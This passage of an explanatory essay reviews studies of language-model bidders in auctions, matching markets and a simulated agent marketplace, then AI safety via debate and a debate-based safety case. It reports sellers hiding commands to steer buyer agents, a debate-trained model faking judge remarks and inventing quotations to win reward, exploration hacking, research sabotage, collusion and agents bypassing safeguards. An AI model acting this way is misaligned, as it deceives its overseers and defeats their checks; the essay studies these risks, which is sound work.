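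- **Being cautious.** Telling applicants to avoid risk raised ranking errors to about 19%, and bidders given the same attitude bid even further below their values. An honest bid is best for cautious and bold bidders alike, so nothing in the rules called for this change.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that prompts to plan ahead led models to second-guess themselves. A model that understood why honesty was best would have had no reason to do so. But one prompt about rivals reduced the average error from $3.16 to $2.13. It said that all bidders were rational and knew this about each other, then asked whether there was a strategy they would all converge on.

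### Better bids without better explanations

To check whether models that bid better also explained the auction better, Zhu and colleagues searched 21,990 plans for phrases that showed, for example, knowledge of the payment rule or reasoning about rivals.

Bids improved after the note about payment, but none of the 600 plans repeated the note's point. When the researchers asked models to consider the worst that could happen with each bid, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but the average error fell only slightly, from $3.24 to $3.07.

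The plans were still good evidence of what a model was about to do. When a plan named an amount, the bid almost always matched it. But the quality of the plans was a poor guide to which instructions improved the bids. The worst-case prompt produced better plans than the note about payment, but only the note improved the bids. The test has limits, because it looked for set phrases in plans of about 70 words, and a model may have used a reason it didn't write down.

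### Stronger models and a reworded rule

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues repeated the auctions with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the ordinary instructions, these models bid within $0.03 of their values on average, so there was almost no error for the helpful notes to correct. Many of their plans contained a proof that honesty was a dominant strategy. This proof was the main argument in 55% of GPT-5's plans and 43% of Sonnet 5's, compared with at most 1.2% for any older model.

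The researchers then described the same auction as a menu, an approach that had helped people understand why honesty is safe. They told each bidder that its "price to win" was the highest bid among its rivals, and that it would win and pay this price if it bid more. With this description, Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini's from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid honestly.

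In 145 plans, Sonnet 5 correctly worked out the equilibrium for the wrong auction. It used the first-price formula, which with three bidders means bidding two thirds of one's value. A bidder with a value of $45 would therefore bid $30 and lose to a rival who bid $35, although it could have won and paid $35. Sonnet 5 also left the clock auction at less accurate prices when the instructions described the bidders' values as related. A model that bids perfectly under one description of a rule may therefore bid badly under another.

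### Honest lists under different matching rules

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. Every applicant could see everyone's preferences and priorities. This makes profitable lies as easy as possible to find, so it is a hard test for a mechanism. The researchers described the same markets as matching job seekers with companies, students with high schools, or parents with nurseries, and ran each combination of model, rules, preferences and description 100 times.

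Besides ordinary deferred acceptance, they tested an efficiency-adjusted version that gives some applicants better places but is not strategy-proof. Suppose Ada and Ben both apply first to City, which prefers Ada and rejects Ben. Ben applies to Hill and displaces Cleo, who applies to City and displaces Ada, who goes to Lake. Ben and Cleo now want each other's places. Ada's application to City caused this and gained her nothing. The adjusted version removes City from her list and starts again, so Ben gets City, Cleo gets Hill and Ada still gets Lake. The matching is no longer stable, because Ada prefers City to Lake and City prefers her to Ben.

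They also tested top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof but not always stable. It lets applicants trade their priorities. In the original market of Ada, Ben and Cleo, City ranks Ben first and Hill ranks Cleo first, but Ben wants Hill and Cleo wants City. Ben and Cleo trade, and each gets their first choice. Ada has to take Lake, although City prefers her to Cleo.

In another strategy-proof mechanism, applicants simply choose in random order. The table shows how often applicants submitted honest lists.

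| Mechanism | Strategy-proof? | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The comparison with people is closest in the first two rows, where the researchers used preferences and instructions from a human experiment by Claudia Cerrone and two colleagues. The human figures in the other rows come from separate experiments with different instructions.

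The models were more honest than people under both versions of deferred acceptance. People had been more honest under the adjusted version than under the ordinary one, but the models were more honest under the ordinary one, as the theory would suggest. The example prompt that Hoshino and colleagues print for ordinary deferred acceptance also contains the extra steps of the adjusted version. This is probably a printing error, since the two conditions gave different results, but if the models saw that text, the comparison between the two versions would mean much less.

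The results for top trading cycles fit the theory less well. Both models were nearly always less honest under it than under deferred acceptance. Compared with the adjusted version of deferred acceptance, which is not strategy-proof, top trading cycles usually made GPT-5.2 more honest but Gemini less honest. If all the lists had been honest, every matching would have been efficient, which here means that no applicant could get a better place without someone else getting a worse one. With the false lists, fewer than half the matchings were efficient in some of the job markets.

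The description of the market also affected honesty. GPT-5.2 submitted fewer honest lists as a job seeker than as a student or a parent, although the problem was the same. Across both models and all the market rules, honest lists averaged 58.2% in the job market, 62.0% for high schools and 62.1% for nurseries. These averages are too low to cover only the mechanisms in which applicants submit lists. They probably include markets where the models negotiated instead, scored as zero, which would make the gap between settings look smaller than it was.

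The researchers also tested Boston's old school assignment rule, under which an applicant can gain by submitting a false list. Both models submitted false lists far more often under this rule, and those lists usually got them a place at least as good as a truthful list would have. Under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance, false lists were less common and less successful. Even in markets where a false list could help, it often gave the applicant a worse place. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the models had misunderstood the rules or had tried to exploit them and miscalculated.

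The models sometimes named the mechanism or its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. They may have been recalling published theory rather than working out the answer from the rules. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers could use this by publishing clear accounts of how their mechanisms work. But it also means that if models often report honestly in a famous mechanism, that is only weak evidence that they will do so in a new one that no textbook describes.

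### Using models in place of people

A designer who wants to know how people will behave under a new auction format has to pay people to try it. Language models would be a much cheaper substitute if they made the same mistakes. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2026) tests this idea. The group includes all three researchers from the auction study above, so the two papers are not independent.

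They compared five models with people in seven auction formats. The original data from most of the human experiments were not available, so they reconstructed likely bids from published summaries, such as the share of people who bid above their value. They measured error as the average distance between actual bids and the bids theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. The errors in four of the formats were as follows:

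| Bidders | First-price | Second-price | First-price, shared value | Second-price, shared value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 53.7% | 32.3% |

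In the last two columns, the item has the same value to everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of it. The human figures in these columns come from reported profits, so they can be compared with each other but not with those in the first two columns.

The models' errors differed from people's in size and often went in the opposite direction. Where bidders knew their own values, each model's error fell within the estimated human range in at most two of five formats. In second-price auctions, about 92% of people's dishonest bids were too high, while 81% of GPT-4o's were too low.

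Three of the models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, did resemble people in which formats were harder for them. All three made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions, and they did better with a clock than with sealed bids wherever there were enough bids to judge. The five formats with known values form ten pairs, and in eight of those the format that was harder for people was also harder for GPT-4o.

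The other two models were poor substitutes for opposite reasons. Llama, a small model, made enormous errors and did worse in second-price auctions. GPT-5 mini made almost no errors when it was given its value, so there was nothing to rank, but it made large errors when it had to estimate the item's worth. In the clock auctions, its output stated the dominant strategy, but it never completed the procedure, and the researchers recorded no bids from it.

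Shah and colleagues then used the models to predict the effect of two design changes. One was to describe a sealed second-price auction as if each bid were an exit price on a rising clock, a description that leads people to bid more honestly. GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but Gemini's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. The researchers explain that Gemini was already close to honest and had little to gain, which would explain why it didn't improve but not why its error nearly doubled.

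The other change concerned last-second bidding, which Milgrom had seen at charity auctions and which is also common on eBay. In simulated eBay auctions, the winner placed the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 cases when the closing time was fixed, but in only 2 of 30 when a late bid extended the auction. Researchers had found the same contrast between eBay and Amazon's early auctions, which extended after late bids.

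The GPT-4o experiments cost under $400, compared with roughly $15,000 for a similar study with people. Shah and colleagues recommend using several models to narrow down a list of designs, then testing the best ones on people. They also advise checking first that the models reproduce known human results. That check is less informative if the models learned those results from published papers. The method may also become less useful as models improve, because a model that bids like GPT-5 mini can't show a designer where people will make mistakes.

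### Agents that search, talk and negotiate

In all these mechanisms, a participant can do only a few things, such as submit a number or a list. Companies are now building agents that can search for products, exchange messages and make payments, and markets of such agents have fewer fixed rules.

Hoshino and colleagues tried the simplest version, letting their applicants and employers negotiate freely for up to 30 rounds. When they paired them at random in each round, at most 60% of the final matchings were stable in any setting. Letting applicants choose whom to approach worked better. In three settings 99% or 100% of the matchings were stable, but in most settings fewer than 70% were. Under deferred acceptance the share of stable matchings never fell below 86%. Even agents that could see everyone's preferences usually did better with a clearinghouse.

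*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulated market that Microsoft built. In its bigger version, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 acted for businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to search, ask businesses what they offered, consider their proposals and pay for one. The customer gained only if the purchase met every requirement, and gained more at a lower price.

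When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. When agents had to search for themselves, the commercial models still did better than picking the cheapest business with the right items on its menu and ignoring everything else the customer wanted. But several things went wrong that have no place in a standard model of bidding:

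- **Speed beat quality.** All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering something better. In a sealed auction it makes no difference who bids first.
- **More choice led to worse purchases.** A rational buyer can ignore options it doesn't want. But when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.
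- **Sellers could try to give the buyer orders.** The researchers had some restaurants advertise fake awards, invent reviews or warn of food poisoning at their rivals. Others hid commands in their descriptions, such as an official-looking instruction that customers' agents must always choose them. Bansal and colleagues report weaknesses across the models. In auction theory a rival's message may change what a bidder believes, but it can't change whose interests the bidder serves.
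- **Some agents couldn't complete a purchase sensibly.** Qwen3-14b, a small open model, sometimes stopped before paying or bought from one business after another. It also criticised its own actions while carrying them out.

The way the researchers set up the market may explain some of this. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the test of larger searches, and the customers and businesses were invented. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the problems with speed and choice are connected. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses has more text to process and is more likely to receive a poor offer first, which it then tends to accept. A market that collected all the offers before showing them to the agent would remove the advantage of speed, much as the FCC's bidding rounds did.

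None of these four studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the Microsoft trial used only models from 2025 or earlier. Since GPT-5 already bids honestly in a second-price auction, stronger models very likely do too, at least when the instructions describe the auction in the usual way. Their performance in an open marketplace is much harder to guess, because GPT-5 lost far more there than the older GPT-4o when given more businesses to choose from.

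## AI debate as a safety argument built on an incentive theorem

Auctioneers depend on bidders to reveal what they know, and AI developers have a similar problem with the models they train. Developers often train a language model by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. If the raters know too little to check an answer, the model can earn a good rating with one that only looks right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two systems to argue against each other, so that each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

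Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, but if both debaters choose their strongest points, it shows how the rest would have gone. After training, the developer can use the answers without holding a debate.

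Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

### What perfect play lets a weak judge decide

Suppose Alice says that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. The judge can add, and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test all sixteen. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range, Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and they repeat this with that half until one number is left.

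| Round | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 2 from 9 to 12, 1 from 13 to 16 | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 9 to 12 | 1 from 9 to 10, 1 from 11 to 12 | 9 to 10 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 9 to 10 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge finds that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. If she had said six and split the total honestly, Bob would have had nothing false to dispute. For a million numbers, the debate would take only about 20 rounds.

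Irving and colleagues prove a general version. Let *H* be a judge who works in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice can win on question *q* if

there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ ... such that *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, ...) = yes,

where Alice and Bob choose the statements *x* in turn. With perfect play, such a judge can decide any question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Without debaters, the same judge could handle only questions it can answer itself, and with one adviser, only those whose answers it can check.

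The honest debater can win whatever the other side does, so the guarantee is close to a dominant-strategy one, but it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and warn that debate needs extensive testing before anyone trusts it with real people and machines.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes trials of the game with people as debaters and judges. The questions were about physics. Judges had to pass a reasoning test but get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they would need the debaters' help.

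Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters changed the meaning of a word partway through a debate, so the researchers added cross-examination, which let an opponent question a copy of the debater that had seen only the earlier part of the debate. When the debaters were people, a teammate stood in for the copy. Debaters could also exaggerate their confidence. If the honest probability of a claim is 98% and a liar says 99.99%, the liar looks better 98% of the time, so the researchers scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities rather than on how often they won.

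They could not stop one trick, which they call an obfuscated argument. For example, RSA-2048 is a very long number. Standard tests show that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody has published them. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors. She picks a number *X* and says that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without finding a factor.

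Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for producing such arguments. Alice picks a related claim that is about 50% likely to be true, then argues that it is true and that it implies her conclusion. She then defends each of these two steps in the same way. In their logical version, each repetition doubles the number of steps, and exactly one step is false. After ten repetitions there are 1,024 steps, so a judge who checks one at random has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Bob can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, honest argument, and the judge could not tell the two cases apart.

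The researchers believed they could build an argument like this for every physics question they had studied. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the trials don't show how often the trick would work. They concluded that debate can verify only arguments that are small enough for random checks to find an error, or robust enough that a few errors don't matter. The 2018 theorem still holds because a Bob with unlimited computing power would find the flaw, but real debaters can't play that well.

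### New rules and new assumptions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one debater writes out a whole argument, the other disputes one step, and people judge only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In their example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would agree that its method is flawed. If Bob disputes the estimate, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree that the method is flawed is close enough to 75%.

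This theorem requires an argument that people could have checked from beginning to end, and debaters who can predict human judgements accurately. It also limits how sensitive the conclusion can be to those judgements. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most *δ*, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *Kδ*. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*², but otherwise doesn't depend on the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people give wrong answers to some kinds of question.

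Writing everything out is a heavy burden. A programmer would have to document every piece of code so fully that it answered any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to arguments that branch, but changed Bob's job:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
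2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier estimate was too high or too low. She gains if his new estimates show that she was right, and loses if they show the opposite.
4. Alice picks a subclaim to split next. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to find it. Under the new rules, he can give each a 10% chance of being false, and Alice cannot tell where he is wrong. According to the theorem, Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low average payoff with only moderately more computing than she uses.

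An honest Alice can also win, but only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong for the drug to lose its majority, so *ρ* is 4. For a proof in which all twelve steps are necessary, *ρ* is 12. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is true, which makes debate less useful but doesn't let false answers through.

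Low values of *ρ* matter in training because, with *d* levels of subclaims, developers need roughly *ρ*ᵈ debates to get a useful signal. At five levels, that is about 1,000 debates when *ρ* is 4 and about 250,000 when it is 12.

A second theorem guarantees that in equilibrium Alice answers more than 1 − 5*ε* of questions correctly if each of her two conditions fails on at most *ε*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ of them. With *ρ* at 4 and five levels, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires that each condition fail on no more than about one question in 400,000. The debaters' play must also be within a similarly tiny margin of the best possible. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false, and three of the six authors found and fixed the error.

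Some theorists now hope to remove the opposing debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single system proves its answer to a weaker verifier.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers have mostly tested simpler forms of debate than the 2025 protocol. In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but the results were weaker when everyone had the same information.

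In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when only one copy argued, defending a side the researchers had assigned to it. Debate helped, but the final accuracy was not far above the 50% that people would reach by guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall may have been due to chance.

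Human judges also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated early framing. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The effect in ordinary debates may be smaller, because the researchers kept only debates in which the change of style swayed at least one AI judge. But there is some evidence that honesty has an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions they believed.

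Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked at when a critic helps a weaker AI judge check answers to programming and logic problems. The critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its criticisms. In the other two, the judge tended to summarise the criticisms without checking them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and letting the debaters reply to each other added nothing.

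These experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates, while the theorems describe debaters who play to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to play both roles in debates about mathematics problems. The model solved a problem as Alice and criticised the solution as Bob, and a weaker model acted as judge.

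When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all her solutions contained fake remarks from the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy held up and peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob.

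Bob learned to fool the judge too. In early runs he won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the researchers had to limit their length. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations from Alice's work. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to this kind of cheating unless developers restrict the players. They also found that the reward influenced the players more than the instructions did. Bob learned to attack solutions even when told to confirm correct ones, and Alice learned to answer correctly even when told to give wrong answers. This supports the idea that incentives can shape AI behaviour, but it also means that mistaken incentives will do so.

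### The safety case, claim by claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate. Most of them worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Their example is an AI agent that does research on AI for the company that built it. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The company has used prover-estimator debate to train the agent to be honest, which here means giving correct answers.

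| Claim | What a theorem can support | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | Debaters with realistic computing power can play it well enough | Training finds this way of playing, and the agent isn't holding back |
| 2. An agent that plays well is mostly honest | One debate gives nearly the same answer as exploring every argument | Exploring every argument leads to the truth, and small errors don't change the answer |
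| 3. The agent stays honest in use | Nothing specific to debate | Developers keep training it often enough |
| 4. Its remaining errors can't do serious harm | Only a calculation of how many errors to expect | Sabotage takes more bad actions than that |

A proof that good debaters exist doesn't show that training will produce them. The developer can watch for the point where further training brings little improvement. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of such a plateau about 40% of the way through their runs, but the model playing Alice was still less accurate than the same model trained on true answers. A model can therefore settle into a strategy without giving the best answers it could.

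The agent might also hold back deliberately. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model avoids trying some strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater could avoid ever using a good counterargument that it wants to hide. Buhl and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle, but say that their reason is mostly a hunch, and they leave the space for evidence blank. They suggest several tests, such as training Bob further while keeping Alice the same and checking whether her reward falls. They do not yet know how to rule the problem out.

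The theorem mainly supports the honesty part of the safety argument. A process that explored every argument and counterargument and asked a human judge about each would require far too many judgments to run, but a proof could show that debate gives nearly the same answers. The developer would then have to show that the exhaustive process itself finds the truth. Some true claims may be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project is promising. A debater might also define a word differently in separate branches of an argument. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

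The human judgements have to be good too. Random mistakes should average out in training, but the agent would learn to exploit consistent ones. The effect of style that Liu and colleagues measured is a consistent mistake, although detective stories may not be a good guide to judgements about AI research. An AI system would imitate the human judges to save time, so the developer would also need evidence that it imitates them accurately and isn't colluding with the agent. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also leave the evidence for stability blank.

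After deployment, the agent may meet situations it never met in training, or it may have behaved well only because it was being trained. The proposed answer is to keep training it. Debates would assess everything it does, and the company would update it regularly using the same rewards. The safety argument would need evidence that these updates are frequent enough to stop the agent's error rate from rising.

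**Tolerance for error.** Buhl and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that each remaining error is a deliberate attempt to do harm. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and 0.1% of them are bad. The expected 10 bad actions are probably too few if sabotage takes 50, but if it takes five, the argument fails. The developer would have to estimate how many it takes by studying how sabotage might work. The agent might also do harm slowly, through statements that are misleading but technically true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes a related point with a formal model in which a debater can win with a correct answer and still choose its arguments to serve another purpose.

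The last two claims fail wherever a single error could be disastrous, which Buhl and colleagues think will probably be the case for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope developers could still use a carefully confined agent to research how to make later systems safe. They judge the argument "not strong with current techniques" and suggest combining it with independent evidence, such as tests of the agent's behaviour and studies of its internal workings.

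*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while work on AI has tended to treat it as a justification that developers write after building the system.

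## Which lessons of market design carry over to AI participants

Participants in the residency match and the spectrum auctions overlooked many chances to exploit the rules. AI agents may overlook far fewer, and there are two opposing views about what that means for incentive theorems.

Hoshino and colleagues argue that markets of AI agents may need stricter guarantees of strategy-proofness than markets of people, which would make incentive theorems more important. Their language models gamed Boston's old school assignment rule and, unlike people, reported their preferences truthfully less often under the efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance than under the ordinary one. People may overlook a small, obscure reason to lie, but agents that read and calculate better might find it. The evidence for this is mixed, because many of the models' false lists under the adjusted rule got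 them worse school places.

On the other view, theorems matter less, because a capable agent can act in ways that no theorem covers. A bidder in an auction model chooses a bid, but a software agent with internet access might also read other bidders' files, register under several names or attack the auctioneer's server. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

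### What it costs to find a better move

Both views can be right, as a simple model shows. Suppose a participant looks for a way to beat the honest strategy whenever the expected gain is greater than the cost of looking. If *p* is the chance that the search succeeds, *G* is the gain if it does (less any expected penalty) and *s* is the cost of the search, the participant searches when

*pG* > *s*.

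Suppose a matching market has 10,000 applicants. The designer can choose a rule with an exact guarantee, under which no applicant can ever gain by submitting a false list, or one with an approximate guarantee, under which one applicant in a thousand could gain, as in the residency match. Suppose that gain is worth $20,000. Under either rule, the software may also have flaws that the theorem does not cover, such as a way to alter other people's lists. An applicant who looks for such a flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of finding one and gaining $50,000. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

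| What the applicant looks for | Expected gain | Search costs $2,000 | Search costs $100 | Search costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful false list, exact guarantee | $0 | Not worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| A useful false list, approximate guarantee | $20 | Not worth it | Not worth it | Worth it |
| A flaw outside the model | $500 | Not worth it | Worth it | Worth it |

A person might need weeks for the search, at a cost of $2,000. At that price nobody searches, so the two rules work equally well. At $1 everybody searches. Under the approximate rule, ten applicants gain a total of $200,000 by submitting false lists, which the exact rule would have prevented. But a hundred applicants also gain $5 million from a flaw in the software, and the exact rule does not prevent that.

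As Hoshino and colleagues argue, the exact guarantee matters more than it used to, because it once added nothing and now saves $200,000. But it prevents only about 4% of the total gain from cheating, so a designer who relied on it alone would leave most of that gain available.

The approximate guarantee can also fail without warning. If the cost of a search drops from $21 to $19, applicants go from never looking for a useful false list to always looking for one. A designer would learn very little about what happens at $1 from years of honest lists submitted by applicants who faced a cost of $100.

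Agents can also share the cost of a search. If all 10,000 applicants use the same AI model, one $2,000 search costs them 20 cents each. A proof that honesty is a dominant strategy doesn't protect against coordinated cheating, because it assumes that participants act alone. That assumption is less safe when the participants are copies of one model. Emil and Fay had to agree on a plan before they could cheat the Vickrey auction, but two copies with the same instructions might arrive at the same plan without exchanging a message.

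Participants can also gain more from flaws outside the model than the table suggests. The most an applicant can gain from submitting a false list is a post at her favourite hospital, but an agent that controls the matching software could gain much more.

The model assumes that participants report honestly unless they find a misreport that benefits them more, but people and language models both misreport even when they have nothing to gain. It also measures gains by what the agent wants, which the designer may not know. Milgrom lists perfect rationality among the unrealistic assumptions behind the most celebrated theorems in economics. More capable agents would make that assumption more realistic, but the designer would find it no easier to know what they want.

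### Rules that don't depend on beliefs

In a 1987 survey of trading processes, Robert Wilson, who designed the FCC's first auction format with Milgrom, argued that game theory works best when it analyzes the consequences of rules that everyone really knows. He thought it was weaker when it assumed that everyone also knows what the participants believe about each other, and he wanted theorists to keep reducing their reliance on such assumptions. Economists now use "Wilson doctrine" for the aim of designing mechanisms that don't depend on fine details of people's beliefs.

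Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s how much a seller who knew the bidders' beliefs exactly could gain by ignoring this advice. Suppose Dora and Emil each value a painting at either 100 or 40, and there is a 70% chance that their values are the same. In a second-price auction, Dora gains only if she values the painting at 100 and Emil values it at 40, in which case she pays 40 and gains 60. If her value is 100, her expected gain is 30% of 60, or 18.

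The seller can take that 18 with a compulsory side bet. Dora pays an extra 31.5 if Emil bids 100 and receives 13.5 if he bids 40. If her value is 100, the bet costs her 18 on average, her entire expected gain. If her value is 40, the bet costs her nothing on average. Emil has to make the same bet on Dora's bid. Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy for anyone who takes part, because bidders can't affect their own side bets. On average, the seller receives the full value of the painting.

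But the seller needs the 70% to be right. If the true figure is 60% and the bidders know it, a bidder who values the painting at 40 loses 4.5 on average by taking part, and so stays away.

A designer usually knows even less about the beliefs of AI bidders. Their expectations may change with a new version of the model, and Zhu and colleagues found that rewording a rule changed some models' bids. Wilson's advice therefore matters more for AI participants. Second-price auctions and applicant-led deferred acceptance follow it, because honesty is best for bidders and applicants whatever they believe about the others. In a first-price auction, the best bid depends on those beliefs. However, Wilson's advice deals only with what participants believe, so it doesn't help if they can do things the designer never considered.

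### How confidence in the premises combines

An incentive theorem describes a real market only if all its premises hold. The deployed rules must match the modelled rules, and the participants must have only the modelled actions, want what the model says they want, act alone and find the best strategy. Suppose a designer is 95% confident of each of these five premises. If failures are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If no two premises ever fail together, the five 5% risks add up to 25%, which leaves a 75% chance. A designer who doesn't know how the failures are related can count on only 75%. To count on 95% for all five, the designer would need to be 99% confident of each.

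The problem grows when a system takes many steps. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a proof that an AI system will behave safely, given a mathematical model of the world. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, they put the chance that the system is safe at (1 − *ε*)ⁿ or more. If *ε* is 0.1%, this minimum is about 90% over 100 steps but only about 37% over 1,000.

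These figures are lower limits, because a market can work well even after one of the premises has failed, as the residency match did with couples. If the designer's market would still work in 80% of such cases, its overall chance of working is 95%, which is the guaranteed 75% plus 80% of the remaining 25%. That 80% may be high partly because people don't search hard for ways to exploit the market. If capable agents reduced it to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 80%, even if the designer's confidence in the premises stayed the same.

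A designer may also have to be less confident that AI bidders will act alone. Even if bidders acted alone in 95 of the last 100 auctions, that record covers only those bidders, and AI agents may collude more often if collusion is easier for them.

### Simulated bidders and bidders that search

Designers often test their rules by simulating randomly drawn participants, as Newman and colleagues did for the television spectrum auction. These simulations can estimate how a rule performs with typical participants, but they don't show the most a participant could gain by searching for the cases where the rule performs worst.

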